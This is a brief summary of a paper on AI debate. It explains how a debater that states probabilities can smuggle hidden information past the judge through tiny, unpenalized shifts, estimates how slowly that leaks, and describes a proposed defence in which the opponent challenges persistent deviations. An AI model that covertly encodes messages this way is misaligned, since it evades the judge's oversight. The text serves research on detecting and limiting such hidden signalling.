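*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how a debater can reveal hidden information in the 2023 protocol, where it states probabilities and is not penalized for small inaccuracies. The debater can shift each probability slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact and still win. The information revealed is proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift. As a rough illustration, shifting a fair coin's probability by 0.1 percentage points reveals about three millionths of a bit per toss, so revealing most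 of one yes-or-no fact would take hundreds of thousands of tosses.

That leak is slow, but debaters who write ordinary sentences have much more freedom than ones who state probabilities. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge small deviations that persist over many rounds. This reduces how much a debater can reveal through such deviations, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't guarantee that the transcript contains no other hidden information.
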